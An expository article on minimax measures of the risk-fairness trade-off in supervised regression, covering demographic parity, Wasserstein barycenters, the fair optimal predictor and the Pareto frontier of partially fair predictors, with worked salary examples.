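# Minimax measures of the trade-off between risk and fairness in supervised learning

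## Prediction error, group fairness and worst-case guarantees

Minimax measures of the trade-off between risk and fairness are results in statistics and machine learning about how much accuracy a predictor loses when it must treat demographic groups alike. A program that predicts salaries or loan repayments from past records usually predicts best when it may treat men and women, or ethnic groups, differently. A minimax result gives the smallest error that any learning method can guarantee across a whole class of situations when it must meet a fairness requirement and learn from a limited sample. *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) develops this approach for predicting numbers. Later work covers other models and yes-or-no decisions, and *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi,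 2025) extends the regression results well beyond linear models.

### Predictors and their error

A supervised learning method takes in n examples, each of which records some features of a person (schooling, job title, region) and an outcome, such as a salary. It returns a predictor, a function that guesses a new person's outcome from their features. The task is called classification if the outcome is a category, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", and regression if it is a number.

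The theory treats the population as a fixed probability distribution and the examples as independent draws from it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in the textbook chapter *Classification* that these are strong assumptions. Real populations change, and a prediction can change the outcome, for example when a forecast that a student will drop out leads the school to intervene.

Regression usually scores a guess by its squared error, the square of the gap between guess and outcome. If three people with the same features and group earn 28, 30 and 35 thousand, guessing their average, 31, gives a mean squared error of (9 + 1 + 16)/3, about 8.7. Guessing 33 gives (25 + 9 + 4)/3, about 12.7. The difference is exactly 4, the square of the distance from 31 to 33.

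The same arithmetic holds for any distribution. Under squared error the best guess is the average outcome among people who share the same features and group, and the function that returns this average for everyone is the optimal predictor, f*. Any other predictor has the error of f* plus its own mean squared distance from f*. No predictor can remove the error of f*, which comes from differences between people whom the data do not tell apart. Chzhen and Schreuder therefore leave it out and define the risk of a predictor f as the distance alone:

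R(f) = Σ w_s · E[ (f(X, S) − f*(X, S))² | S = s ]

X stands for the features and S for the group label, or sensitive attribute. The sum runs over the groups, E[ · | S = s ] is the average within group s, and the weights w_s add up to one. If each weight equals the group's share of the population, R(f) is the mean squared error of f minus that of f*. With equal weights, a small minority counts as much as the majority. f* has zero risk under any weights, even if its predictions are far off for some people.

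R(f) cannot be computed directly from test cases because f* is unknown in practice. Comparing two predictors is easier because, with population weights, the noise cancels and the difference in their risks equals the difference in their ordinary mean squared errors.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For a classifier that accepts or rejects applicants, this means equal acceptance rates. For a regression predictor, the share of people with a predicted salary above 40 thousand, or above any other cut-off, must be the same in each group, which is a stronger condition than equal averages. A lender who applies one common cut-off to such predictions will accept every group at the same rate. Barocas and colleagues note that using different cut-offs for different groups can undo this.

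Deleting the group label from the data does not guarantee parity, because other features carry much of the same information. In the same chapter's example, a visit to a single website only weakly predicts a person's sex, but a whole browsing history can predict it well.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on one of the groups. Second, when groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor.

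Their own proposal, equalized odds, requires equal error rates across groups, meaning that among people with the same true outcome, predictions must have the same distribution in every group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) instead compares individuals, and requires that any two people who are similar for the task receive similar treatment. The minimax results discussed here mostly concern demographic parity, which is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically.

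### Worst-case guarantees

The smallest error a learning method can achieve with n examples depends on which distributions it must handle. For a single distribution the problem is trivial, because a method that ignores the data and always returns that distribution's f* has no error. But no method can guarantee a good result on every distribution. In classification with infinitely many possible feature values, any method at any sample size does about as badly as a coin toss on some distribution.

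Minimax analysis works between these extremes. It starts with a class of distributions, for example all those in which the average outcome is a weighted sum of ten features. For one learning method, it then asks for the largest expected error over the class, where "expected" means averaged over the samples that the method might receive. Every other method has a worst-case error of its own, and the minimax risk is the smallest of them all:

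minimax risk = inf over methods, of sup over distributions in the class, of E[R(f̂)]

where f̂ is the predictor that the method returns, and "inf" and "sup" are the smallest and largest values, or the limits that these approach.

Mathematicians bound the minimax risk from above and below because they cannot test every method. To prove an upper bound, they find one method whose error never exceeds some value on any distribution in the class, so the minimax risk cannot exceed that value either. To prove a lower bound, they show that every possible method errs by at least some amount on some distribution in the class. When the two bounds differ only by a constant factor at all sample sizes, they determine the rate, which is how the error depends on the sample size n and the number of unknowns. A user can work out from the rate how much more data it takes to halve the error, but not how large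 the error is at, say, n = 500.

In ordinary linear regression, the upper and lower bounds on the risk almost match. Suppose that the average outcome is a weighted sum of d features with unknown coefficients, and that outcomes vary around it with variance σ². Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on a sample of n observations. Each coefficient adds roughly σ²/n to the risk, for a total of roughly σ²d/n. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the expected risk is exactly σ²d/(n − d − 1).

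Mourtada (2019) proves in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that no method has a smaller worst-case error than least squares, for any distribution of the features that allows a finite worst-case error. A method's worst error over all possible coefficients is at least its average error when the coefficients are drawn at random. If they are drawn from a normal distribution centred at zero, the method with the smallest average error is ridge regression, a variant of least squares that pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero, and there is a formula for its error. As the normal distribution widens, the pull weakens and the error of ridge regression rises to that of least squares, which is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error of every method.

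A second result shows that the minimax risk is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1), however the features are distributed. The leverage ℓ of a data point is the amount by which its fitted value changes when its observed outcome changes by one unit. Mourtada shows that the minimax risk equals σ² times the average of ℓ/(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the leverage of one point among n + 1. The leverages of all n + 1 points add up to d, so the average of ℓ is d/(n + 1). Because ℓ/(1 − ℓ) is convex, its average is at least its value at ℓ = d/(n + 1), which is d/(n − d + 1).

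For ten coefficients and salaries that scatter with a standard deviation of 5 thousand (σ² = 25), the formulas give these risks, in squared thousands:

| Sample size n | Simple rate σ²d/n | Lower bound, any features | Exact minimax risk, Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 27.8 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.253 |

At n = 1,000, the predictor is typically about 500 away from f*, and the simple rate is accurate enough. At n = 20, the simple rate gives less than half the true value.

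Such exact results are rare. Mourtada credits Tsybakov with establishing the order d/n for bounded outcomes in 2003, using arguments from information theory. Those arguments apply to many more models but tend to lose constant factors. Chzhen and Schreuder use such arguments in their linear model, so their bounds determine a rate but not an exact value.

The class must also be chosen carefully, because the minimax risk of linear regression is infinite if the features have a positive probability of falling on a lower-dimensional plane. Group labels create this problem. A random sample of n people from two equally large groups has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of containing nobody from the second group. Such a sample puts no limit on the error of a guess about that group's average, so the worst-case expected error is unbounded. Chzhen and Schreuder take the number of people sampled from each group as given,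 and their guarantees hold with high probability instead of on average.

A fairness requirement changes the problem by shrinking the set of permitted methods. Chzhen and Schreuder admit a method only if its predictor reaches the chosen level of fairness with high probability on every distribution in the class. Fukuchi admits methods whose predictors approach demographic parity as the sample grows. Either way, a more accurate method that ignores the requirement does not count. (Some work on fairness uses "minimax" for protecting the group with the largest error, which is a different problem: here the worst case ranges over distributions.)

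### Two groups with different salaries

The model Chzhen and Schreuder analyse in full is a linear regression in which each group has its own fixed offset. The features have the same distribution and coefficients in every group, so groups differ only in the offset. Chzhen and Schreuder also suggest interpreting a predictor as a rule for setting salaries.

Suppose a company has two equally large groups of staff, A and B. The optimal predictor f* predicts an average salary of 30 thousand in group A and 34 thousand in group B, and the two distributions of predictions are otherwise identical. Two people with the same features, one from each group, receive predictions 4 thousand apart, such as 37 thousand and 41 thousand. Demographic parity fails because a larger share of group B than of group A has a predicted salary above any cut-off within the range of predictions.

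Suppose first that the company knows f* exactly. It can reach parity in many ways. Predicting 32 for everybody would work, but would discard everything the features reveal. Raising each prediction in group A by 4 keeps that information and has a risk of ½ × 4² + ½ × 0² = 8 squared thousands. The lowest risk that any predictor with parity can have depends on how far apart the two distributions are. Chzhen and Schreuder measure this with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. More data cannot reduce this minimum risk, the part of the error that they call the "price of fairness".

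In practice the company doesn't know the offsets of 30 and 34 and has to estimate them from a sample. Suppose it has records for 50 people in each group, with the same scatter of 5 thousand as before. Even if it knew what every feature is worth, its estimate of each offset would have a standard error of 5/√50, or about 0.7, and its estimate of the gap would have a standard error of 1. It could easily find a gap of 3 or 5 instead of 4. Closing a gap of 3 would leave group A 1 thousand behind, while closing a gap of 5 would put it 1 thousand ahead.

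With p features and K groups, the model has p + K unknown parameters. Without a fairness requirement, its minimax rate is σ²(p + K)/n, in line with ordinary linear regression. This rate is the risk due to estimating the parameters. The remaining question is how it combines with the risk added by the fairness requirement when a method must guarantee a level of fairness without knowing the true gap.

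## Putting risk and unfairness on one scale

If a company already knows f*, the least risk that demographic parity can add is equal to the unfairness of f*, as two research teams proved in 2020. Unfairness here is a particular measure of the distance between the groups' prediction distributions, and it has the same unit as risk, which is squared thousands in the salary example.

### The distance between two groups

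Sort the members of a group by their predictions. The group's quantile function Q(t) gives the prediction at rank t, with t running from 0 to 1, so Q(0.5) is the median and 90% of the group have predictions of at most Q(0.9). The Wasserstein-2 distance W2 between two groups is the root mean squared gap between their quantile functions:

W2² = ∫₀¹ ( Q₁(t) − Q₂(t) )² dt

The general definition, which doesn't use ranks, is based on the plan for moving one distribution onto the other that has the smallest total squared distance, with each squared distance weighted by the amount of probability moved. On a line, this plan preserves order. For example, suppose two people at 0 and 4 have to move to 5 and 7. Sending 0 to 5 and 4 to 7 gives a total squared distance of 25 + 9 = 34, while sending 0 to 7 and 4 to 5 gives 49 + 1 = 50.

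*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) compares W2 with two related measures that use the same curves. W1 is the average absolute gap across ranks, and W∞ is the largest gap at any rank.

In the salary example, the curves of groups A and B are 4 thousand apart at every rank, so all three distances are 4. Groups usually differ in spread as well as in average. For two normal distributions, W2² is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. So two groups with the same average prediction are still apart if predictions vary more in one of them.

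### The barycenter and the unfairness U

With several groups, one can ask which single distribution lies closest to all of them. The barycenter is the distribution ν that minimises the weighted sum of squared W2 distances to the groups. Since W2 compares values rank by rank, each rank is a separate problem, and the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to a set of values is their weighted average. The quantile function of the barycenter is therefore

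Q_bar(t) = Σ w_s · Q_s(t)

The barycenter differs from the pooled distribution of the groups. If predictions cluster tightly around 30 in group A and around 34 in group B, the pooled distribution has two humps, while the barycenter has one, at 32, with the same shape as each group's distribution.

Chzhen and Schreuder define the unfairness of a predictor f as the smallest value of that weighted sum:

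U(f) = min over ν of Σ w_s · W2²( ν_s, ν )

where ν_s is the distribution of f's predictions in group s. U(f) is zero exactly under demographic parity.

For two groups the formula simplifies. At a given rank, let the groups' values be q₁ and q₂. Their weighted average is w₁q₁ + w₂q₂, which lies w₂|q₁ − q₂| from the first value and w₁|q₁ − q₂| from the second. The weighted sum of squares is

w₁w₂²(q₁ − q₂)² + w₂w₁²(q₁ − q₂)² = w₁w₂(q₁ − q₂)²

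because w₁ + w₂ = 1. Averaging over all ranks gives

U(f) = w₁ · w₂ · W2²( ν₁, ν₂ )

With more than two groups, U is the sum of the same expression over all pairs. In the salary example with equal weights, U(f*) = ½ × ½ × 4² = 4.

### The smallest risk of a fair predictor

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently proved that

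min { R(f) : f satisfies demographic parity } = U(f*)

The proof first shows that no fair predictor can do better than U(f*). Take any predictor f with parity, and let ν be the distribution of its predictions, which is the same in every group. For each person, f replaces the value f*(x, s) with f(x, s). Taken over the whole of group s, these replacements form one plan for moving the group's original distribution onto ν, and their mean squared size is the cost of the plan. No plan costs less than the squared W2 distance, so

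R(f) ≥ Σ w_s · W2²( ν_s*, ν ) ≥ U(f*)

where ν_s* is the distribution of f* in group s. The second inequality holds because U(f*) is the smallest value that the sum can take for any ν.

It remains to find a fair predictor whose risk is U(f*). Give each person the barycenter's value at the rank they hold in their own group. Every group then has the barycenter as its distribution of predictions, so parity holds. A person at rank t in group s moves from Q_s(t) to Q_bar(t), which is what the cheapest plan requires, and both inequalities become equalities. The resulting predictor is the fair optimum:

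f0*(x, s) = Σ_{s'} w_{s'} · Q_{s'}( F_s( f*(x, s) ) )

F_s(v) is the share of group s whose optimal prediction is at most v, which is the rank within s of a person with prediction v. The value of f0* for that person is the average of the optimal predictions at the same rank in every group. Computing the rank requires the person's group label, so f0* is an aware predictor.

Chzhen and colleagues explain the formula with salaries. A candidate's counterpart is the person with the same rank in the other group, and the fair salary for both is the weighted average of their two market salaries. Their theorem uses the groups' population shares as weights, but Chzhen and Schreuder allow any weights. Later work, such as *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), builds on the identity to handle causal fairness constraints.

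In the company with two equally large groups, f0* adds 2 thousand to every prediction in group A and subtracts 2 thousand from every prediction in group B. Both group averages become 32, and the two people with predictions of 37 and 41 both get 39. The risk is ½ × 2² + ½ × 2² = 4, which equals U(f*) and is half the risk of raising group A alone by 4. Predicting 32 for everybody would have a risk of 4 plus the variance of the predictions within a group.

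The fair optimum does not always shift all predictions in a group by the same amount. Suppose that predictions are normal in both groups, with mean 30 and standard deviation 3 in group A, and mean 34 and standard deviation 5 in group B. Then W2² = 16 + 4 = 20 and U(f*) = 5, and the barycenter is normal with mean 32 and standard deviation 4. One standard deviation above the group mean, the prediction rises from 33 to 36 in group A and falls from 39 to 36 in group B. Two standard deviations below the mean, it is 24 in both groups and does not change. Three standard deviations below the mean, it falls from 21 to 20 in group A. So f0* lowers the predicted salaries of roughly the lowest 2% of group A, although that group is worse paid on average.

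f0* never reverses the order of two people in the same group, because it applies an increasing function to their optimal predictions, but it can reverse the order of people in different groups. For example, when the groups differ only by the offset of 4, a member of A with an optimal prediction of 37 receives 39, and a member of B with an optimal prediction of 38 receives 36.

### Why the theorem rules out ties

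The theorem assumes that the distributions ν_s* have no atoms, meaning that no single predicted value has positive probability within a group. Linear regression with Gaussian features meets this condition. The condition fails when the features take only a few values, as job grade and region do, because many people then share the same optimal prediction.

The lower bound still holds when there are ties, but there may be no fair predictor that reaches it. Suppose that everyone in group A has identical features and an optimal prediction of 30, while half of group B has an optimal prediction of 28 and the other half 36. With equal weights, the gap between the groups is 2 over the lower half of the ranks and 6 over the upper half, so U(f*) = ¼ × (4 + 36)/2 = 5. But any function of the features and the group gives everyone in A the same prediction, so parity requires everyone in B to get that prediction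 too. The best choice is 31, with a risk of 9.

Randomizing the predictions closes the gap. If a coin toss decides whether each member of A gets 29 or 33, and the two halves of B get 29 and 33, parity holds and the risk is 5. Chzhen and colleagues use a similar method in their algorithm. They add a tiny random number to each prediction, for instance within 0.00001 of zero, to break ties and give everyone a distinct rank. Although the noise is negligible, in this example it can leave two people in group A with the same features 4 thousand apart by chance.

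### Who bears the cost

The theorem holds for any weights, but the weights determine how far each group has to move. If group A has a weight of 0.9 and group B has a weight of 0.1, the common average is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 34 = 30.4. Group A moves by 0.4 and group B by 3.6, and the squares of these distances are 0.16 and 12.96. The weighted average of the squares is 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 12.96 = 1.44, which again equals w₁w₂ × 16. This is well below the 4 obtained with equal weights, although the gap between the groups is the same.

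Chzhen and Schreuder discuss three choices of weights: proportional to the groups' population shares, equal, or inversely proportional to those shares. If group A makes up 90% of the staff and group B 10%, the choices work out as follows, in thousands for salaries and squared thousands for costs:

| Weights | A, B | Common average | Cost in A | Cost in B | U(f*) | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
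| Proportional | 0.9, 0.1 | 30.4 | 0.16 | 12.96 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Equal | 0.5, 0.5 | 32.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | +1.6 |
| Inverse | 0.1, 0.9 | 33.6 | 12.96 | 0.16 | 1.44 | +3.2 |

Proportional weights move the minority almost all the way to the majority, and inverse weights do the reverse. Both give U(f*) = 1.44, so a value of U means little without the weights. The ordinary mean squared error over all staff, which always counts people equally, rises by 1.44 with proportional weights, 4 with equal weights and 11.68 with inverse weights.

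Only proportional weights leave the company's total pay unchanged. Equal weights raise its average pay from 30.4 to 32. Chzhen and Schreuder's remark that equal weights require no increase in the salary budget is true only if the groups are equally large or have equal average pay to begin with.

The choice of weights is a value judgement that data cannot settle. Chzhen and Schreuder leave it to people who know the application and its social setting. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), which repairs training data by moving each group to a barycenter, uses equal weights to treat all groups equally. It notes that Gordaliza and colleagues, who first proposed such repairs, used population shares. However, equal weights make each member of a smaller group count for more than each member of a larger one. With a 90:10 split, one minority member counts as much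 as nine majority members under equal weights, and as much as 81 under inverse weights.

Squared costs are also the same for increases and decreases of equal size. The 12.96 in group B comes from a pay cut of 3.6 thousand. If B had started at 30 and A at 34, the same weights and squared cost would have given B a raise of 3.6 thousand. These are opposite outcomes for someone who sets salaries, but for a bank that forecasts repayments, either shift makes the forecasts for the small group much less accurate than those for the large one.

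The fair prediction also depends on the loss function. Chzhen and Schreuder extend the theorem to other powers of the error. With absolute error, the fair value at each rank is the weighted median of the groups' values instead of their weighted average. If group A has weight 0.9 and group B has weight 0.1, everyone at a given rank gets group A's value, and all of the added error falls on group B.

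### Total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

Researchers have more often measured departures from parity with two other distances. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the shares of the two groups with predictions below the cut-off. Total variation is the largest difference between the groups' shares over all sets of predicted values, including those below a cut-off, so it is never smaller than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Chzhen and Schreuder turn each distance into a measure of unfairness by adding up the distances from each group's distribution to that of the whole population. For two groups, this sum equals the distance between their distributions, whatever the groups' sizes.

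Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances are easy to interpret when someone will apply a cut-off to the predictions. *Fair Regression via Plug-In Estimator and Recalibration*, another 2020 paper by Chzhen, Denis and the same three colleagues, tests several methods on data about crime in communities. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.45 on these data, so at some cut-off the groups' acceptance rates would differ by 45 percentage points. The paper's fairness correction reduces the distance to 0.09 but raises the mean squared error from 0.020 to 0.031. None of these numbers measures how far apart the groups' predictions are.

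Multiplying every prediction by a constant c changes neither distance, but it multiplies U by c². Chzhen and Schreuder count this in favour of U. If all predicted salaries grow tenfold, the gap of 4 thousand becomes 40 thousand, and a measure of disparity should reflect that increase. The argument is convincing for salaries but weaker for scores used only to rank applicants, since a lender who rescales the cut-off along with the scores accepts the same people. U also has units, so one cannot compare its value for a salary predictor with its value for a predictor of exam marks.

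Two cases show what each measure leaves out. In both, the groups have equal weights, and predictions in group A are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 thousand. In the first case, predictions in group B are 4 thousand higher at every rank. In the second, the groups have the same predictions, except that the top 1% in group B are 40 thousand higher than the top 1% in group A.

| Measure | Everyone 4 thousand apart | Top 1% 40 thousand apart |
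|---|---|---|
| U | 4 | 4 |
| W1 (average gap) | 4 | 0.4 |
| W∞ (largest gap) | 4 | 40 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Total variation | 0.38 | 0.01 |

U does not distinguish a moderate gap for everyone from a very large gap for a few people. The other two measures show how many people a gap affects but not how large the gap is. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* between the squared W2 distance, which reflects how far predictions must move to align the groups, and total variation, which reflects what share of people receive disparate predictions.

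Total variation also reacts strongly to trivial differences. Suppose predictions in group A are the whole thousands from 21 to 60, all equally common, and those in group B are the same numbers plus 0.01. The two groups share no values, so total variation is at its maximum of 1, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1/40 and U with equal weights is 0.000025.

U has its own weakness, because when the weights follow population shares, the same gap in predictions produces a smaller U if one group is small. If a group makes up 1% of the population and its predictions are 4 thousand lower than everyone else's, U is 0.01 × 0.99 × 16, or about 0.16. With two groups of equal size and the same gap, U is 4. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the same in both cases.

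A small U does limit the Kolmogorov–Smirnov unfairness. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that

U_KS(f) ≤ (1 / smallest weight) · √(8C) · U(f)^(1/4)

where C is the weighted average of the highest densities that the predictions reach in each group. The reason is geometric. Suppose that at some cut-off the shares of two groups differ by k. If one group's density never exceeds C, its cumulative share can change by at most C per unit, so the difference takes a distance of at least k/C to shrink to zero. The area between the two cumulative curves is therefore at least that of a triangle with height k and base k/C, which is k²/(2C). That area equals W1, so k is at most √(2C·W1). W1 is no larger than W2, and W2 is of the order of √U, which leads to the fourth root.

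The bound is too loose to be of much practical use. When everyone is 4 thousand apart, the highest density is about 0.1 per thousand and the right-hand side is about 2.5, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two groups can never exceed 1. The inequality guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 only if the gap shrinks to about 0.006 thousand, although a gap of 1 thousand is already small enough to achieve this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance also gives no upper bound on U. If the top 1% of group B were 400 thousand ahead instead of 40, U would rise from 4 to 400 and the distance would stay at 0.01.

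## Partial fairness and the exact trade-off curve

Full parity costs U(f*), and a company may decide that this is too much. Chzhen and Schreuder therefore also study predictors that remove only part of the unfairness. They fix a number α between 0 and 1 and require

U(f) ≤ α · U(f*)

α is the largest share of the unfairness of f* that a predictor may keep. The constraint is demographic parity when α = 0 and allows f* itself when α = 1. Chzhen and Schreuder call the constraint α-relative improvement and write fα* for the lowest-risk predictor that meets it. We again assume that the company knows f* exactly, so all of the risk comes from the constraint.

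A relative limit is easier to choose than an absolute one. "Keep at most a quarter of the unfairness" means the same for salaries as for exam marks, but few people could say how many squared thousands of unfairness are acceptable. However, α alone does not determine the size of the remaining gap. With α = 1/4, a company that starts with a gap of 4 thousand may keep 2 thousand, and one that starts with 40 thousand may keep 20 thousand. Wang and colleagues instead cap the distance between any two groups at a fixed amount.

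### The best partially fair predictor

The solution is a weighted average of the two predictors at the ends of the scale:

fα*(x, s) = √α · f*(x, s) + (1 − √α) · f0*(x, s)

Every prediction moves the same fraction, 1 − √α, of the way from its optimal value to its fully fair value. With α = 1/4, it moves halfway. In the company with two equally large groups, the average in group A rises from 30 to 31 thousand and the average in group B falls from 34 to 33. The two people with optimal predictions of 37 and 41 get 38 and 40. The gap between the group averages is now 2, so the unfairness is ¼ × 2² = 1, a quarter of the original 4. Everyone's prediction has moved by 1 thousand, so the risk is also 1.

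With α = 1/2, predictions move 29% of the way, or about 0.59 thousand. The group averages become 30.59 and 33.41, the unfairness is 2, and the risk is about 0.34.

The square root appears because U is a squared distance, so halving the gap already divides U by four. For two groups, Wang and colleagues give a short derivation that makes this visible. At a given rank, let q₁* and q₂* be the optimal predictions in the two groups, and q₁ and q₂ the new ones. Let m be the weighted average of the two new values and g the gap between them, with m* and g* for the optimal values. Then

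w₁(q₁* − q₁)² + w₂(q₂* − q₂)² = (m* − m)² + w₁w₂(g* − g)²

Unfairness depends only on the gaps, so changing the average adds risk without reducing unfairness. The best predictor keeps m* unchanged and shrinks the gaps to the permitted size with the smallest total squared change. It does this by multiplying the gap at every rank by the same factor, √α.

Raising every prediction in group A by 2 and leaving group B unchanged also narrows the gap from 4 to 2. But this raises the average prediction by 1, so the risk is 1² + ¼ × 2² = 2, twice that of fα* at the same level of unfairness.

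A company that has both f* and f0* can reach any level of fairness in between by changing the weights on their outputs, without training anything new. It should average the two outputs rather than alternate between them. If a coin toss decides for each person whether f* or f0* sets the salary, the average gap also falls to 2, but the risk is 2 instead of 1, because half the salaries change by the full 2 thousand and the rest stay the same.

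### Why nothing cheaper meets the constraint

For any number of groups, Chzhen and Schreuder rely on a geometric lemma that makes no reference to predictors. It concerns points a₁, …, a_K with weights w₁, …, w_K, in any space that has a distance d and in which every weighted set of points has a barycenter. The points could be towns on a map. In the application they are the groups' distributions of optimal predictions, and d is the W2 distance. Let C_a be the barycenter of the points, and define their spread as

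V(a) = Σ w_s · d²( a_s, C_a )

The task is to move the points a₁, …, a_K to new positions b₁, …, b_K that minimize Σ w_s · d²(a_s, b_s) while keeping their spread at most α·V(a). According to the lemma, the best solution is to move each point a fraction 1 − √α of the way along the shortest path to C_a.

The proof first finds a cost that no solution can beat. Take any new positions b that meet the constraint, and let C_b be their barycenter. Then

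√V(a) ≤ √( Σ w_s · d²(a_s, C_b) )

because C_a is the point closest to the original positions, and C_b can be no closer. Travelling from a_s to C_b by way of b_s is at least as long as going directly. This triangle inequality also holds for the weighted root mean square of the distances, a fact known as Minkowski's inequality, so

√( Σ w_s · d²(a_s, C_b) ) ≤ √( Σ w_s · d²(a_s, b_s) ) + √( Σ w_s · d²(b_s, C_b) )

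The last term is the square root of the new spread, which is at most √α·√V(a). Putting the two lines together and rearranging gives

Σ w_s · d²(a_s, b_s) ≥ (1 − √α)² · V(a)

The proposed solution has exactly this cost and satisfies the constraint. Each point moves (1 − √α) times its distance to C_a, so the cost is (1 − √α)²·V(a). This leaves each point at √α times its original distance from C_a, so the weighted squared distances to C_a sum to α·V(a). The spread of the new points is measured from their own barycenter, which cannot give a larger sum, so the constraint holds.

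Suppose three groups have equal weights and averages of 28, 34 and 40, but are otherwise identical. The barycenter is at 34 and the spread is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24. With α = 4/9, each group's average moves a third of the way to 34, giving 30, 34 and 38. The spread is now (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 10.7, which is 4/9 of 24. The increase in risk is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7, which is 1/9 of 24.

The lemma carries over to predictors because, as in the proof for full parity, the risk of f is at least the cost of moving the groups' distributions. On a line, the shortest path between two distributions moves the value at each rank straight from one to the other. The predictor fα* does exactly this, stopping after a fraction 1 − √α of the way to the barycenter, so its risk equals the lower bound:

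R(fα*) = (1 − √α)² · U(f*)

U(fα*) = α · U(f*)

As with full parity, ties can put the closed form out of reach, but the lower bound on the risk still holds.

The formulas also cover groups that differ in spread. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 3 in group A and 5 in group B, U(f*) was 5. With α = 1/4, the means become 31 and 33 and the standard deviations 3.5 and 4.5. The squared distance between the groups is 2² + 1² = 5, so the unfairness is 5/4. The risk is ¼ × U(f*), which is also 5/4.

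Shortest paths to the barycenter also solve related problems. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) measures disparity by the average Wasserstein distance between pairs of groups and finds that the best trade-offs again lie on these paths. Its setting includes predictions with several components and continuous sensitive attributes, such as age. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* extends its results to a relaxed form of counterfactual fairness, which compares the groups only among people with the same underlying ability.

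### Is a mild relaxation cheap?

Under the formula, a predictor allowed to keep half of the unfairness has (1 − 0.707)², or about 8.6%, of the risk under full parity. Chzhen and Schreuder infer that one can cut unfairness by a constant factor without a large increase in risk.

Half of the unfairness is a good deal more than half of the gap, however. For the company with two equally large groups, the whole range looks like this, with gaps in thousands and risks in squared thousands:

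| α | Remaining gap | Share of gap closed | Risk | Share of the cost of full parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 3/4 | 3.46 | 13% | 0.07 | 1.8% |
| 1/2 | 2.83 | 29% | 0.34 | 8.6% |
| 1/4 | 2.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 25% |
| 1/10 | 1.26 | 68% | 1.87 | 47% |
| 1/100 | 0.40 | 90% | 3.24 | 81% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 4.00 | 100% |

The predictor that "halves unfairness" closes only 29% of the gap in predicted salaries. Halving the gap itself requires α = 1/4 and adds a quarter as much risk as full parity, about three times as much as halving unfairness adds.

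The claim is still partly right after this correction, because early steps toward parity add less risk than later steps of the same size. Closing a given share of the gap adds the square of that share of the total increase in risk at full parity. The first tenth of the gap therefore adds 1% of the total increase, and the last tenth adds 19%.

This discount has little to do with fairness, though. Since f* has the smallest possible squared error, any small departure from it is cheap. Adding 0.4 thousand to every salary in the company would have a risk of only 0.16 and leave the gap where it was. Taking square roots removes the discount altogether:

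√R(fα*) + √U(fα*) = √U(f*)

Here √R is the typical distance, in thousands, between a prediction and its optimal value, and √U is half the remaining gap when two groups have equal weights. Each reduction of 1,000 in the gap moves predictions by another 500, regardless of how much of the gap has already been removed.

Chzhen and Schreuder extend their lemma to other powers q of the error, with unfairness defined by the same power, and the fraction of the path becomes 1 − α^(1/q). With q = 1, where the loss is the absolute error, the risk is (1 − α) times that of full parity, so removing half of the unfairness adds half as much risk as removing all of it. The risk added by a small reduction in unfairness therefore depends on how harm grows with the size of an error. For a lender whose losses rise in proportion to the error of its forecasts, the added risk is proportional to the unfairness removed.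 If an error twice as large does four times the damage, the first reductions in unfairness add little risk.

The curve is also steep near exact parity. Chzhen and Schreuder observe that even a slight relaxation of exact parity reduces the risk noticeably, and in the table, keeping 1% of the unfairness reduces the added risk by 19%. But 1% of the unfairness corresponds to 10% of the gap, or 400 in salary, which the staff of group A might not consider slight.

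All these percentages are relative to the increase in risk from full parity, which may itself be small compared with the noise. If salaries scatter around f* with a standard deviation of 5 thousand, f* has a mean squared error of 25. Halving the gap raises this to 26, and full parity raises it to 29. The root mean squared error rises from 5.00 thousand to 5.10 thousand with half the gap and 5.39 thousand with full parity.

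### One number fixes the frontier

A predictor Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good in both risk and unfairness and strictly better in at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the predictors that no other predictor dominates. Someone who cares only about risk and unfairness has no reason to choose a predictor off the frontier.

Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the frontier consists exactly of the predictors fα* with α from 0 to 1. A predictor with a share α of the unfairness of f* has at least the risk of fα*, so it either matches fα* in both risk and unfairness or is dominated by it. No predictor can dominate fα*, because any predictor with less unfairness has higher risk. Any predictor more unfair than f* is dominated by f*, which has zero risk.

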